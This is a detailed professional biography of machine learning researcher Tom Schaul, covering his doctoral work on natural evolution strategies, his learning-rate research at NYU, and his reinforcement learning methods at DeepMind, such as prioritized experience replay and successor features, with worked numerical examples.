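# Tom Schaul: a professional biography, from IDSIA to Google DeepMind

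## Education, doctorate at IDSIA and postdoc at New York University, 2000–2013

Tom Schaul is a machine learning researcher from Luxembourg who works at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory in London. He is best known for his work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Since 2024 he has also written about AI systems that improve themselves. He trained under Jürgen Schmidhuber and Yann LeCun, two central figures in neural network research. Several themes of his recent writing go back to papers from those years.

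### From Luxembourg to Lugano

Schaul grew up in Luxembourg, where he finished school at the Lycée Classique in Diekirch in 2000. That year he won a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in South Korea. He studied computer science at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, with exchange years at Waterloo and Columbia, and received his master's degree in 2005. His thesis, "Evolving a Compact Concept-based Sokoban Solver", was about a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares but cannot pull them back. Eric Baum was one of his two advisers, and from 2005 to 2007 Schaul worked on planning in complex problems at Baum Research Enterprises.

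In 2007 Schaul joined IDSIA, the Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, as Schmidhuber's doctoral student. His degree came from the Technical University of Munich (TU München). Schmidhuber was the link between the two institutions. He had been co-director of IDSIA since 1995, and TU München (2004) announced his appointment to its professorship in cognitive robotics. He held that chair until April 2009 and headed the Munich robotics group, according to a faculty profile, ALaRI's *Schmidhuber Jürgen*. Schaul did his research in Switzerland and submitted his thesis in Munich on 6 June 2011. The informatics faculty accepted it on 28 June, with Schmidhuber as one of two examiners, and Schaul graduated summa cum laude.

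The two men wrote about two dozen papers together, most of them with other members of the group. Two of the papers won best-paper prizes, one at an evolutionary computation conference in 2009 and the other at the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in 2010. Sun Yi, another IDSIA researcher, was first author of both.

### The basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Training a network means changing the parameters until the outputs are good. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how steeply the error rises or falls with each parameter (the gradient), then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. If it is too high, they overshoot good values, and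 if it is too low, training is slow.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring it the most reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state.

Schaul's thesis was on black-box optimization, which means searching for the best settings without a gradient to follow. For example, an engineer can measure how long a robot keeps its balance under given controller settings, but may have no formula linking the settings to the result.

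### Natural evolution strategies

Schaul's doctoral work was mostly on natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of black-box methods. In his thesis, *Studies in Continuous Black-box Optimization*, Schaul (2011) dates the original work to 2007 and describes it as joint with Daan Wierstra. Sun Yi and Tobias Glasmachers contributed heavily to the later versions. Schaul says in the preface that the published work was not his alone, but he programmed the algorithms and ran and analysed all the experiments in the thesis himself.

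An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of good candidates and mutates them. NES keeps a probability distribution over candidates and improves the distribution. Write it as π(x|θ), where x is a candidate and θ stands for the distribution's own parameters. For a bell curve these are the centre μ and the width σ. If f(x) is the score of a candidate, the quantity to raise is the expected score of a candidate drawn from the distribution:

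J(θ) = E[f(x)]

The obvious plan is to follow the gradient of J uphill. But f is a black box, and its slope is unknown. A standard identity gets round the problem:

∇J(θ) = E[f(x) · ∇ log π(x|θ)]

The only gradient on the right-hand side is that of log π, which the designer can compute because they chose π. The score f(x) enters only as a number. The method therefore draws a batch of candidates, scores each one, multiplies each score by the gradient of log π at that candidate, and averages the results. It then shifts θ in the direction of that average, which moves the distribution towards high-scoring candidates.

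This does not work on its own, as an example with a one-dimensional bell curve shows. The gradient of log π with respect to the centre μ is (x − μ)/σ². Suppose the search has almost found the optimum and σ has shrunk to 0.01. The score of a candidate one σ above the centre is then weighted by 0.01/0.0001 = 100. With a score of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the centre jumps by 100, ten thousand times the width of the distribution, and the search has to start over. A lower learning rate only delays the problem, because the weight keeps growing as σ shrinks. If the distribution is wide instead, with σ = 100, a candidate one σ above the centre gets a weight of only 0.01, and the search hardly moves.

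The natural gradient fixes both cases. It measures the size of a step by how much the distribution itself changes, whatever numbers happen to describe it. In practice this means multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇ log π · (∇ log π)ᵀ], which gives the update

θ ← θ + η F⁻¹ ∇J(θ)

where η is the learning rate. For the centre of a bell curve, F is 1/σ². At σ = 0.01 that is 10,000, so the weight of 100 becomes 0.01. With the same score and learning rate as before, the centre now moves exactly as far as the candidate that earned the score. At σ = 100 the corrected weight is 100, again one σ.

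The basic algorithm still required too much computation and was too fragile for general use. A bell curve in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 parameters, and inverting the Fisher matrix F directly takes a number of operations that grows with the sixth power of d. Exponential NES, the 2010 version, changes coordinates at every step so that F becomes the identity matrix and doesn't need to be inverted. The number of operations then grows only with the third power of d. The group also replaced raw scores with ranks, so that rescaling f makes no difference. Adaptation sampling adjusts the learning rate during the search by testing whether a rate 50% higher would have favoured better candidates. If so, the algorithm raises the rate by 10%. Otherwise, it gradually moves the rate back towards its starting value.

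In *Exponential Natural Evolution Strategies*, Glasmachers, Schaul and colleagues called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) the most competitive algorithm in the field. CMA-ES also searches with a bell curve and adapts its shape. The fullest comparison is in the journal paper *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2014), which draws on benchmarking that Schaul did alone in 2012. The benchmarks compared exponential NES with adaptation sampling to BIPOP-CMA-ES, a variant with restarts that had won the 2009 edition of the contest. They used a public collection of 54 functions, 30 of them with noise added to the scores. Exponential NES performed similarly on a large fraction of the functions, significantly better on 6 and significantly worse on 18. BIPOP-CMA-ES did better on most of the noisy functions.

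NES did better at training a small neural network to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. The network received the cart's position and the poles' angles but no speeds, so it needed some memory. A run counted as a success if the poles stayed up for 100,000 time steps. The best earlier algorithm, CoSyNE, had needed a median of 410 trials, and two NES variants roughly halved that. One of them, separable NES, ignores correlations between parameters, so each update takes little computation. It could handle networks with up to 1,120 weights.

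NES did not displace CMA-ES on general benchmarks, and its more lasting contribution is probably theoretical. Youhei Akimoto and colleagues showed in 2010 that CMA-ES, which its designers had put together from separate heuristics, follows an approximate natural gradient. Wierstra and colleagues concluded that CMA-ES could arguably be counted as a member of the NES family. Over the same years, the group came to make more modest claims for NES. *Natural Evolution Strategies*, a 2011 preprint by Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, presented the family as "more principled" than established evolutionary algorithms. The journal version describes a "relatively clean derivation" and gives some of the credit to well-chosen heuristics.

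### Curiosity, software and the measurement of intelligence

The rest of the thesis is more varied. One chapter concerns functions that take so many resources to evaluate that only a few trials are possible. Schaul applied artificial curiosity, a theme of Schmidhuber's group, which means seeking out whatever one will learn the most from. His algorithm fits a statistical model to the trials so far. For each untested candidate, it computes the expected improvement in the score and the expected gain in information. It then picks the next trial from the candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts. The chapter offers only a proof of concept, but it makes explicit the trade-off between using what one knows and finding out more. This is the problem of exploration in reinforcement learning, to which Schaul returned a decade later. A related 2011 paper proposed using data compression programs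 to measure how interesting a stream of data is.

Another chapter covered neural networks trained to play Go and how well the skills they learned on small boards carried over to large ones. The code for all of this went into PyBrain, an open-source machine learning library in Python. Schaul was first author of the 2010 paper that presented it, with seven co-authors.

The paper from these years that bears most directly on his later interests contains no experiments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, asked how one could test an agent for general intelligence, as opposed to skill at one task. They started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

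Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, and adding ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 1,024. The definition is elegant, but nobody can use it. No algorithm can compute K in general, and the formula ignores time, so an agent that needs a billion years per move scores as well as a fast one.

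Schaul and colleagues proposed three repairs:

- Complexity becomes the length of an actual description plus the logarithm of the time the environment takes to run, and both are computable.
- The agent gets a fixed time budget and divides it between a learning phase, which does not count, and an evaluation phase, which does. The agent itself decides when to switch, and cannot switch back. If the test rewarded improvement instead, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first.
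- The tester draws environments at random, simple ones more often, and averages the scores. The longer the test runs, the more accurate it gets.

The environments were to be games, because games have clear scores, run fast and vary enormously. This requires a language for describing games that is compact enough for a random string to have a fair chance of being playable. Schaul and his co-authors anticipated the objection that most random games would be pointless. They answered that pointless games do not affect a ranking, because every agent fails the impossible ones and every competent agent wins the trivial ones, so the interesting games decide the order. This is true of the ranking, but playing the useless games still takes computing time, and they conceded that one might want to screen games beforehand. They also acknowledged that the test could measure only what the chosen language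 can express.

The paper's discussion of what a game is cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that learning a concept meant learning to play the "language-game" it belongs to. Schaul's 2024 essay on self-improving AI also centres on language games.

### Learning rates at New York University

From 2011 to 2013 Schaul was a postdoctoral researcher in LeCun's laboratory at New York University's Courant Institute, with a fellowship from Luxembourg's National Research Fund from 2012. His collaboration with LeCun was much narrower than the one with Schmidhuber. Its two conference papers, both from 2013, are about how to avoid setting learning rates by hand.

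Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one or a few training examples at a time. This is fast but noisy. A high learning rate makes quick progress at first but then leaves the parameters bouncing around the optimum, so practitioners choose a starting rate and a schedule for lowering it. The right choices vary by problem, and finding them requires training the network many times.

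Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012), in *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, derived the rate from the data. They imagined that each training example pulls a parameter towards its own preferred value, and that these values scatter around the true optimum. A step then brings the parameter closer on average, but it also adds noise from the particular example drawn. Minimizing the expected error after the next step gives, for each parameter,

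rate = (mean gradient)² / (curvature × mean squared gradient)

Curvature is how fast the slope changes. For a parameter with curvature 2, a mean gradient of 1 and a gradient variance of 3, the mean squared gradient is 1² + 3 = 4, so the learning rate is 1/(2 × 4) = 0.125. Without noise it would be 1/2 = 0.5. Near the optimum the mean gradient shrinks while the noise stays. At a mean gradient of 0.1 the rate is 0.01/(2 × 3.01), or about 0.0017, so the rate falls automatically as training converges. If the data change and the examples' gradients start to point the same way again, the rate rises, which no fixed schedule can do. In a simulation where the optimum jumped every 300 steps, the rate recovered after each jump with a very short delay.

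The algorithm, vSGD, replaces the unknown quantities with running averages and roughly doubles the cost of a training step. The authors compared it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and several adaptive methods on two standard sets of images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and 10,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10. For ordinary gradient descent they tried 68 combinations of settings on every task and kept the best. They did no tuning for vSGD, shown here in the version with a separate rate for each parameter. These are the errors on test data after six passes through the training set, averaged over ten runs from different random starting points:

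| Task | vSGD, untuned | Gradient descent, best of 68 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no hidden layer | 7.50% | 7.60% |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 2.42% | 2.34% |
| Digits, two hidden layers | 2.16% | 2.15% |
| CIFAR-10, no hidden layer | 66.05% | 61.06% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 57.72% | 58.85% |
| CIFAR-10, image reconstruction (squared error) | 11.05 | 10.29 |

By the authors' count, vSGD was better than the tuned rival, or statistically tied with it, in four of the six cases. The comparison favored the rival, because they had picked its settings on the same test data. vSGD's worst loss, on CIFAR-10 without a hidden layer, was a case of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Its error was much lower than the rival's on the training data (45.61% against 54.78%) but higher on new images. The formula reduced the training error quickly, as designed,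 but that was the wrong goal for a small data set.

Schaul and colleagues concluded that their method "completely eliminates" the need for manual tuning, but six small benchmarks were not enough to support such a broad claim. The second paper, *Adaptive learning rates and parallelization for stochastic, sparse, non-smooth gradients* (Schaul and LeCun, 2013), addressed some practical gaps. It extended the method to batches of examples processed in parallel and to gradients that are mostly zero, and it replaced the curvature estimate with a more robust one.

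Choosing and tuning a learning-rate schedule nevertheless remained normal practice. In *AutoSGD*, Surjanovic, Bouchard-Côté and Campbell (2025) still gave the "non-trivial" effort of tuning a schedule as their reason for proposing an automatic method. Schaul also remained interested in the problem, and his home page lists optimization "with minimal hyperparameter tuning" among his research topics. The 2012 paper's acknowledgments thank Shane Legg for the joke in its title. Schaul had tried to make Legg's definition of intelligence practical, and in 2013 he joined DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded.

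### The video game description language

"Measuring Intelligence through Games" (2011) did not provide a language for describing a wide range of games. Existing languages covered mostly board games or very narrow families of games, and the paper suggested breaking a classic video game into components that could be used to build others. The video game description language (VGDL) of 2013 does something close to that for two-dimensional arcade games.

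A VGDL game consists of two short text files, one describing the rules and the other laying out a level as a grid of characters. The rules have four parts: the objects and their behavior, the effects of collisions between them, the conditions for winning and losing, and a key matching characters to objects. *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019) gives the example of the ghosts in Pac-Man, which chase the player but flee after the player eats a power pellet. VGDL has a built-in type for objects that behave this way, so the designer only has to name it.

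Later papers credit the language differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) attributes the first proposal to Marc Ebner and colleagues, while *Planning from video game descriptions* (2021) cites Schaul alone. Ebner and five other researchers, including Schaul and his earlier co-author Julian Togelius, published a proposal for such a language in 2013. The same year, Schaul presented a language with working code in his own paper, which was runner-up for the best-paper award at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games.

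The General Video Game AI competition, built on VGDL, followed in 2014. Its organizers at the University of Essex wrote their own Java version of the VGDL software. According to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), entrants submit a program that must play ten games only the organizers have seen, so they cannot tune it to a particular game. The programs also cannot read the game descriptions, according to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019). This addressed a complaint that Schaul and colleagues had made in 2011 about the competition's best-known predecessor, Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, where agents received the full rules, which favored reasoning over learning.

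The competition was still some way from the test of intelligence they had imagined. The 2011 plan was to sample games at random from the language, but people wrote the competition's games, about 60 of which were available for practice by 2016. In some tracks, programs could also try moves in a simulator before making them, which rewards searching ahead as much as learning. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how the competition grew to include tracks in which programs design new levels or rules. VGDL has since been put to a use its designers could hardly have planned for. In *Game Generation via Large Language Models* (2024), a language model uses it to write the rules and levels of new games.

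## Reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, 2013–2019

Schaul joined DeepMind Technologies as a senior researcher in 2013. Google bought the company in 2014, and he stayed on as a senior research scientist. DeepMind already had ties to IDSIA. Legg had written his doctoral thesis there under Hutter. Wierstra, who had started the work on natural evolution strategies with Schaul, had also moved to DeepMind. In 2013, he and six others wrote the company's first paper on learning to play Atari video games. Schmidhuber has said that a co-author of a 2010 paper on Atari-Go, a simplified form of the board game Go, later joined DeepMind.

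In 2014 Schaul, Ioannis Antonoglou and David Silver published a set of tests for optimization algorithms that continued Schaul's work from New York. After that Schaul wrote mainly about reinforcement learning. Silver co-authored most of his main papers from this period.

### One value function for many goals

An ordinary value function serves a single goal. If a robot has learned how good each position in a building is for reaching the kitchen, that knowledge does not help it find the lift. In 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed Horde, a system that trains many value functions in parallel, one for each goal. Each learns separately, so what the system learns about one goal does not carry over to similar ones.

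Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with one function that takes the goal as a second input:

V(s, g; θ)

Here s is the state, g is the goal and θ represents the network's parameters. Neighboring goals tend to have similar values, just as neighboring states do, so a network can learn from some goals and estimate the values for others. The approach also covers predictions unrelated to reward. In their slides, Schaul and colleagues gave the example of how long a battery will last if the agent stands still or keeps moving. Schaul had already published a paper with Mark Ring in 2013 on using such predictions to describe the agent's current situation.

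An agent sees only a small share of all possible pairs of state and goal. The method therefore puts the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then searches for a short list of numbers for every row and column, such that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) reproduces the known value for that pair. A world with 100 states, each of which can also be a goal, has a table of 10,000 entries. Lists of seven numbers for every row and column contain only 1,400 numbers in total, so they have to capture regularities in the table, which are then used to fill in the missing entries. Two networks learn to produce the lists, one from the state and the other from the goal, so the method can also handle states and goals that were never in the table. In a small maze, it trained about ten times faster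 than a network that learned everything all at once.

The network's performance on new goals depended on where they were. When it was trained on goals at a random half of the positions in a maze, it performed well enough to be useful on the other half. In a harder test, it was trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and scored 24% on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random behavior scores 0% and optimal behavior 100%. With further training in another maze, a pretrained network needed about 1,000 samples to do well on new goals, compared with 100,000 for a network that started from scratch.

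The largest test was on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with each pellet on the screen as a separate goal. A network trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for other pellets that looked much like those Horde had learned directly. This is weaker evidence than the maze results, because Schaul and colleagues didn't report how well an agent would play using these maps. Training also tended to become unstable when the network learned directly from rewards, without Horde to supply the target values. The researchers set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from" and chose the goals themselves in all the experiments.

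Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the agent a goal at the start of each episode and trains a value function that takes the goal as an input, as Schaul and his co-authors had done. If the agent fails, the method also trains on the episode as if the state it reached had been the goal, so the agent can learn from failed episodes.

### Prioritized experience replay

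Schaul's best-known method from these years chooses which past experiences an agent learns from. The simplest agents use each experience for one update and then discard it. In experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin introduced in 1992, an agent stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN), relied on experience replay. DQN kept the last million transitions, each recording the state, action, reward and next state for one step. After every four new steps, it drew 32 stored transitions at random for training, so it used each one eight times on average.

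Replaying past experiences at random is wasteful when an agent can learn nothing new from most of them. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrated this with a chain of states in which one action leads a step further and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain. With 16 states, an agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts, so its memory holds thousands of nearly identical failures for each success. Schaul and his colleagues compared random replay with a hypothetical oracle that always picked the most useful transition, and the oracle's advantage grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

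Real agents have no oracle, so the authors used the temporal-difference error, the gap between a value estimate and the better estimate available one step later:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose an agent values an action at 6, then takes it, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the error is 4. DQN already computes this error, so using it to measure surprise takes little extra computation.

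Always replaying the transition with the largest error works badly. The agent only updates an error when it replays the transition, so one that looked unsurprising at first might never get a second chance. Random rewards also produce large errors that mean nothing, and the agent would train on a small, repetitive set of memories. The method therefore draws transitions at random, but with unequal probabilities:

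P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The priority pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant, so that no transition has a probability of zero. The exponent α sets how strongly the errors affect the probabilities. For example, suppose three stored transitions have errors of 4, 1 and 1, and the small constant is negligible. With α = 0.5, the formula takes the square roots of the priorities, 2, 1 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With α = 0 all three would be equally likely, and with α = 1 the first would be sampled two thirds of the time. A second version of the method sets the priority to 1 divided by the transition's rank when sorted by error, so that extreme errors have less influence.

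Unequal sampling creates a bias. If an action sometimes pays off and usually doesn't, replaying the surprising successes too often makes the action look better than it is. The method corrects for this by scaling each update with an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1/N · 1/P(i))^β

N is the number of stored transitions. In the example, with β = 1, the weights are 0.67, 1.33 and 1.33. The algorithm divides them by the largest, which gives 0.5, 1 and 1. The first transition comes up twice as often as each of the others but counts half as much, which corrects the bias.

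The benefit remains after the correction because the agent takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones, and it recalculates the error each time. Large steps can badly disrupt a deep network. The correction is also incomplete for most of training. In the main version, β starts at 0.4 and reaches 1 only at the end, because bias matters most when the estimates are about to settle.

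Schaul and colleagues tested the method on DQN and Double DQN, a stronger successor that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. They changed how each algorithm selected past experiences to learn from and lowered the learning rate, but kept everything else the same. Scores here are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert's score.

| Agent and replay method | Median score | Games above human level |
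|---|---|---|
| DQN, uniform | 48% | 15 of 49 |
| DQN, prioritized by rank | 106% | 25 of 49 |
| Double DQN, uniform | 111% | 30 of 57 |
| Double DQN, prioritized by rank | 113% | 33 of 57 |
| Double DQN, prioritized by size of error | 128% | 33 of 57 |

Prioritized replay improved DQN's scores on 41 of the 49 games. The gain in the median score was much smaller for Double DQN, but the agent learned faster. With priorities based on the size of the error, it matched the baseline's performance after 38% of the training time. Schaul and his co-authors had expected the rank-based version to be more robust. They suspected that the two versions behaved alike on many games because both baselines already limited errors to between −1 and 1, so that an error of 4 would count as 1.

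The method's main weakness is noise. If a reward depends on a coin toss, the error stays large however much the agent trains, so the agent keeps replaying a transition it cannot learn to predict. The paper discusses a remedy in the spirit of Schmidhuber's work on curiosity: prioritizing transitions whose error has been changing. In early experiments this did no better than prioritizing by the size of the error alone. The authors noted that their games contained little randomness, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference.

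### Rainbow and dueling networks

By 2017 researchers had proposed many improvements to DQN. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), on which Schaul was the fourth of ten authors, combined six of them in one agent and then removed them one at a time. The full agent reached a median score of 223% on 57 Atari games, compared with 164% for the best earlier agent in the comparison.

Prioritized replay was one of the two most important parts, along with multi-step learning, which counts several steps of actual rewards before relying on an estimate. Removing either caused a "large drop" in the median score, and the full agent did better than either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. This is stronger support for prioritized replay than the original comparison, because the method still helped when combined with the other five improvements.

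Rainbow also changed how priorities are set. It predicts a probability for each of a range of possible returns, and gives a transition higher priority the further this prediction is from its target. Hessel and colleagues suggested that this might handle noise better, because the gap can keep shrinking even when the outcomes are random.

Another of the six parts was the dueling network, from a paper that won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. A dueling network estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the average:

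Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all actions

If a situation has a value of 10 and the three possible actions have advantages of 1, 0 and −1, the actions' values are 11, 10 and 9. Whichever action the agent takes, it learns something about the situation's value, and this improves its estimates for all three actions.

Schaul was the second of six authors, after Ziyu Wang, on "Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning". He probably joined the project after it had started, because "Prioritized Experience Replay" (2015) cites an earlier version by only Wang, Nando de Freitas and Marc Lanctot. The dueling architecture's benefit depended on the rest of the agent. Adding it to Double DQN raised the median human-normalized Atari score from 117% to 151%, but removing it from Rainbow made no significant difference overall, though the architecture helped in some games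 and hurt in others.

### Successor features

Universal value functions use a network to estimate the values for a new goal. Schaul also worked on a method that calculates them, in a series of papers led by André Barreto and Diana Borsa. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) was the first, with Schaul as the fifth of seven authors. It extends an idea that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan published in 1993.

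The method assumes that rewards come from a fixed set of features, such as picking up a certain kind of object. A task is then a list of weights w, which says how much each feature is worth. If φ is the list of features that occur in one step, the reward is the dot product φ · w. For each policy π it knows, the agent learns the successor features ψ, the total of each feature it can expect from now on, with later steps discounted. The value of an action is then

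Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Successor features depend on how the environment works and how the agent behaves, but not on the rewards. When the task changes, the agent only has to substitute the new reward weights to calculate the value of every policy it already knows.

It then applies what the authors call generalized policy improvement. For each possible action, the agent works out the value of taking it and then following each known policy, and it picks the action with the highest value found:

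π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For example, a robot might have learned one policy for collecting apples and another for collecting batteries. In its new task, each apple earns a reward of 1 and each battery a reward of −1.

| Next action | Policy followed afterwards | Expected apples | Expected batteries | Value in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Apples | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Right | Apples | 3 | 0 | 3 |
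| Left | Batteries | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Right | Batteries | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Both old policies would go left here, because the left has the most apples and the most batteries. Without further training, the robot goes right, which is better for the new task.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good, in every situation, as the best of the known ones if the value estimates are exact. If the estimates are off by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε for γ = 0.9. They also proved a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy, which is tighter when the new task's weights are close to those of a task the agent has already solved.

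In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones, while the value of the objects changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which had about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. The improvement on those 8 is less impressive because the researchers had used the distances to all 12 targets as the features. The four-room experiment is more convincing, since the agent also did well there with features it had learned itself. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018), also dealt with tasks whose rewards fit the formula only approximately.

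Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, joined this work to the universal value functions of 2015. Schaul was the last author, a position that often goes to a senior researcher on the project. Their network takes a description of a policy, z, as an extra input:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

The weights w describe the task to be done, and z describes the task for which the policy would be best. Setting z equal to w gives a universal value function. Trying only the z values from past tasks gives the 2016 method. The agent can also try any other set of policies, including ones it has never followed.

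The paper illustrates the benefit with a traveler who likes coffee and food. One known café has the best coffee and one known restaurant has the best food. Other places offer a bit of both but take some effort to find. An agent trained only on "coffee" and "food" has two policies that each go straight to a known place. Combining them never makes it worth searching for the other places, even when the traveler wants both. The universal version can evaluate policies for mixed tastes and quickly learned to behave almost optimally.

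The larger test used a 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agents trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, and then faced new combinations without further learning. Some of these required them to avoid certain objects, although they had never received a negative reward in training. All the agents did fairly well, but those using the new method clearly beat those using standard universal value functions. Borsa and colleagues noted that this was expected, because the standard functions could not use the fact that rewards were sums over objects. Within the new method, reusing the four training policies worked better than using a policy the network generated for the new task. The difference almost disappeared when the network had trained on a wider range of policies.

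### Larger projects

Schaul also contributed to several projects that others led. A 2017 paper on auxiliary tasks gave agents things to learn besides the game score, such as how to change the pixels in parts of the screen. Max Jaderberg, Volodymyr Mnih and Wojciech Czarnecki were its equal first authors, and Schaul was fourth of seven. He had a larger part in the Predictron, a system from the same year that learns an abstract model of its environment to estimate values. He and Silver were among the five authors marked as equal contributors.

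His role in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was much smaller. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league. Schaul is one of 42 authors on the 2019 *Nature* paper, but not one of the 20 marked as equal contributors. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced StarCraft II as a challenge for reinforcement learning.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use most of these methods. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its own skills, such as crossing a room. On ten of the hardest Atari games, it has the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of experience. The network that chooses between skills and ordinary actions combines the parts of Rainbow, including prioritized replay and the dueling design, with a newer way of predicting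 the range of returns. Lintunen and Machado also call this network a universal value function approximator, although its extra input selects a point in the range of possible returns instead of specifying a goal, as the input in the 2015 design did.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends universal value functions, in the original sense, for industrial control, where the goal is often to hold a quantity at a set level. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) builds on the universal form of successor features.

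Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives prioritized experience replay (PER) its own section, which includes a part headed "Why PER is powerful but risky". Even Wayfarer uses it only in part, since the network that learns the skills samples uniformly from its stored experience.

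## Research on learning plateaus and exploration, 2019–2022

Until 2018 Schaul worked mostly on building better agents, but his main papers of the next four years are about how existing agents learn and explore. Diana Borsa, who had led the work on universal successor features, co-wrote the papers on learning plateaus and on the timing of exploration. Georg Ostrovski, who had co-written Rainbow, worked on the exploration paper and on another about how quickly policies change. According to Schaul's publication list, both also co-wrote a 2019 paper with him on adapting an agent's behavior during training and a 2021 paper on normalization.

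### Ray interference

An agent's score may stall for a long time during training and then rise again. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced some of these plateaus to a combination of two properties, each fairly harmless alone. The first is negative interference, which occurs when a single network learns several things and an update that improves one makes another worse. The second is a coupling between performance and learning. An agent that generates its own training data rarely tries the right action in a task it does badly, so it learns little about that task.

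The paper's smallest example has two situations and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, the second action earns 1 in the second situation, and any other choice earns nothing. The agent's chances of choosing correctly are

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ each belong to one situation, but both situations share θ₃. Raising θ₃ makes the first action more likely everywhere, which helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

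If the agent learns from its own choices, in very small steps, the two chances change at these rates:

dJ₁/dt = 2p₁² − p₁p₂

dJ₂/dt = 2p₂² − p₁p₂

Here p₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and p₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). The first term in each line is the progress from the situation's own rewards, and the second is the loss through θ₃. If the agent chooses correctly half the time in the first situation but only a tenth of the time in the second, p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.09. J₁ then rises at a rate of 0.1025, while J₂, which was already lower, falls at a rate of 0.0063.

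Once J₁ is almost 1 and J₂ almost 0, both rates are tiny. The agent is now close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though a better policy exists. At J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, the rates add up to about 0.0002. At J₁ = J₂ = 0.5, where the agent does equally well on average, they add up to 0.125, more than 600 times as high.

The effect depends on both properties. Without the shared parameter there is no interference, and plateaus become rare. Telling the agent the right answers removes the coupling. The interference is as strong as before, but the saddle points disappear because the agent now gets a strong learning signal where it performs badly. Training on randomly chosen actions also prevents the plateaus. This surprised some of the authors, since researchers usually expect learning from another policy's data to cause problems.

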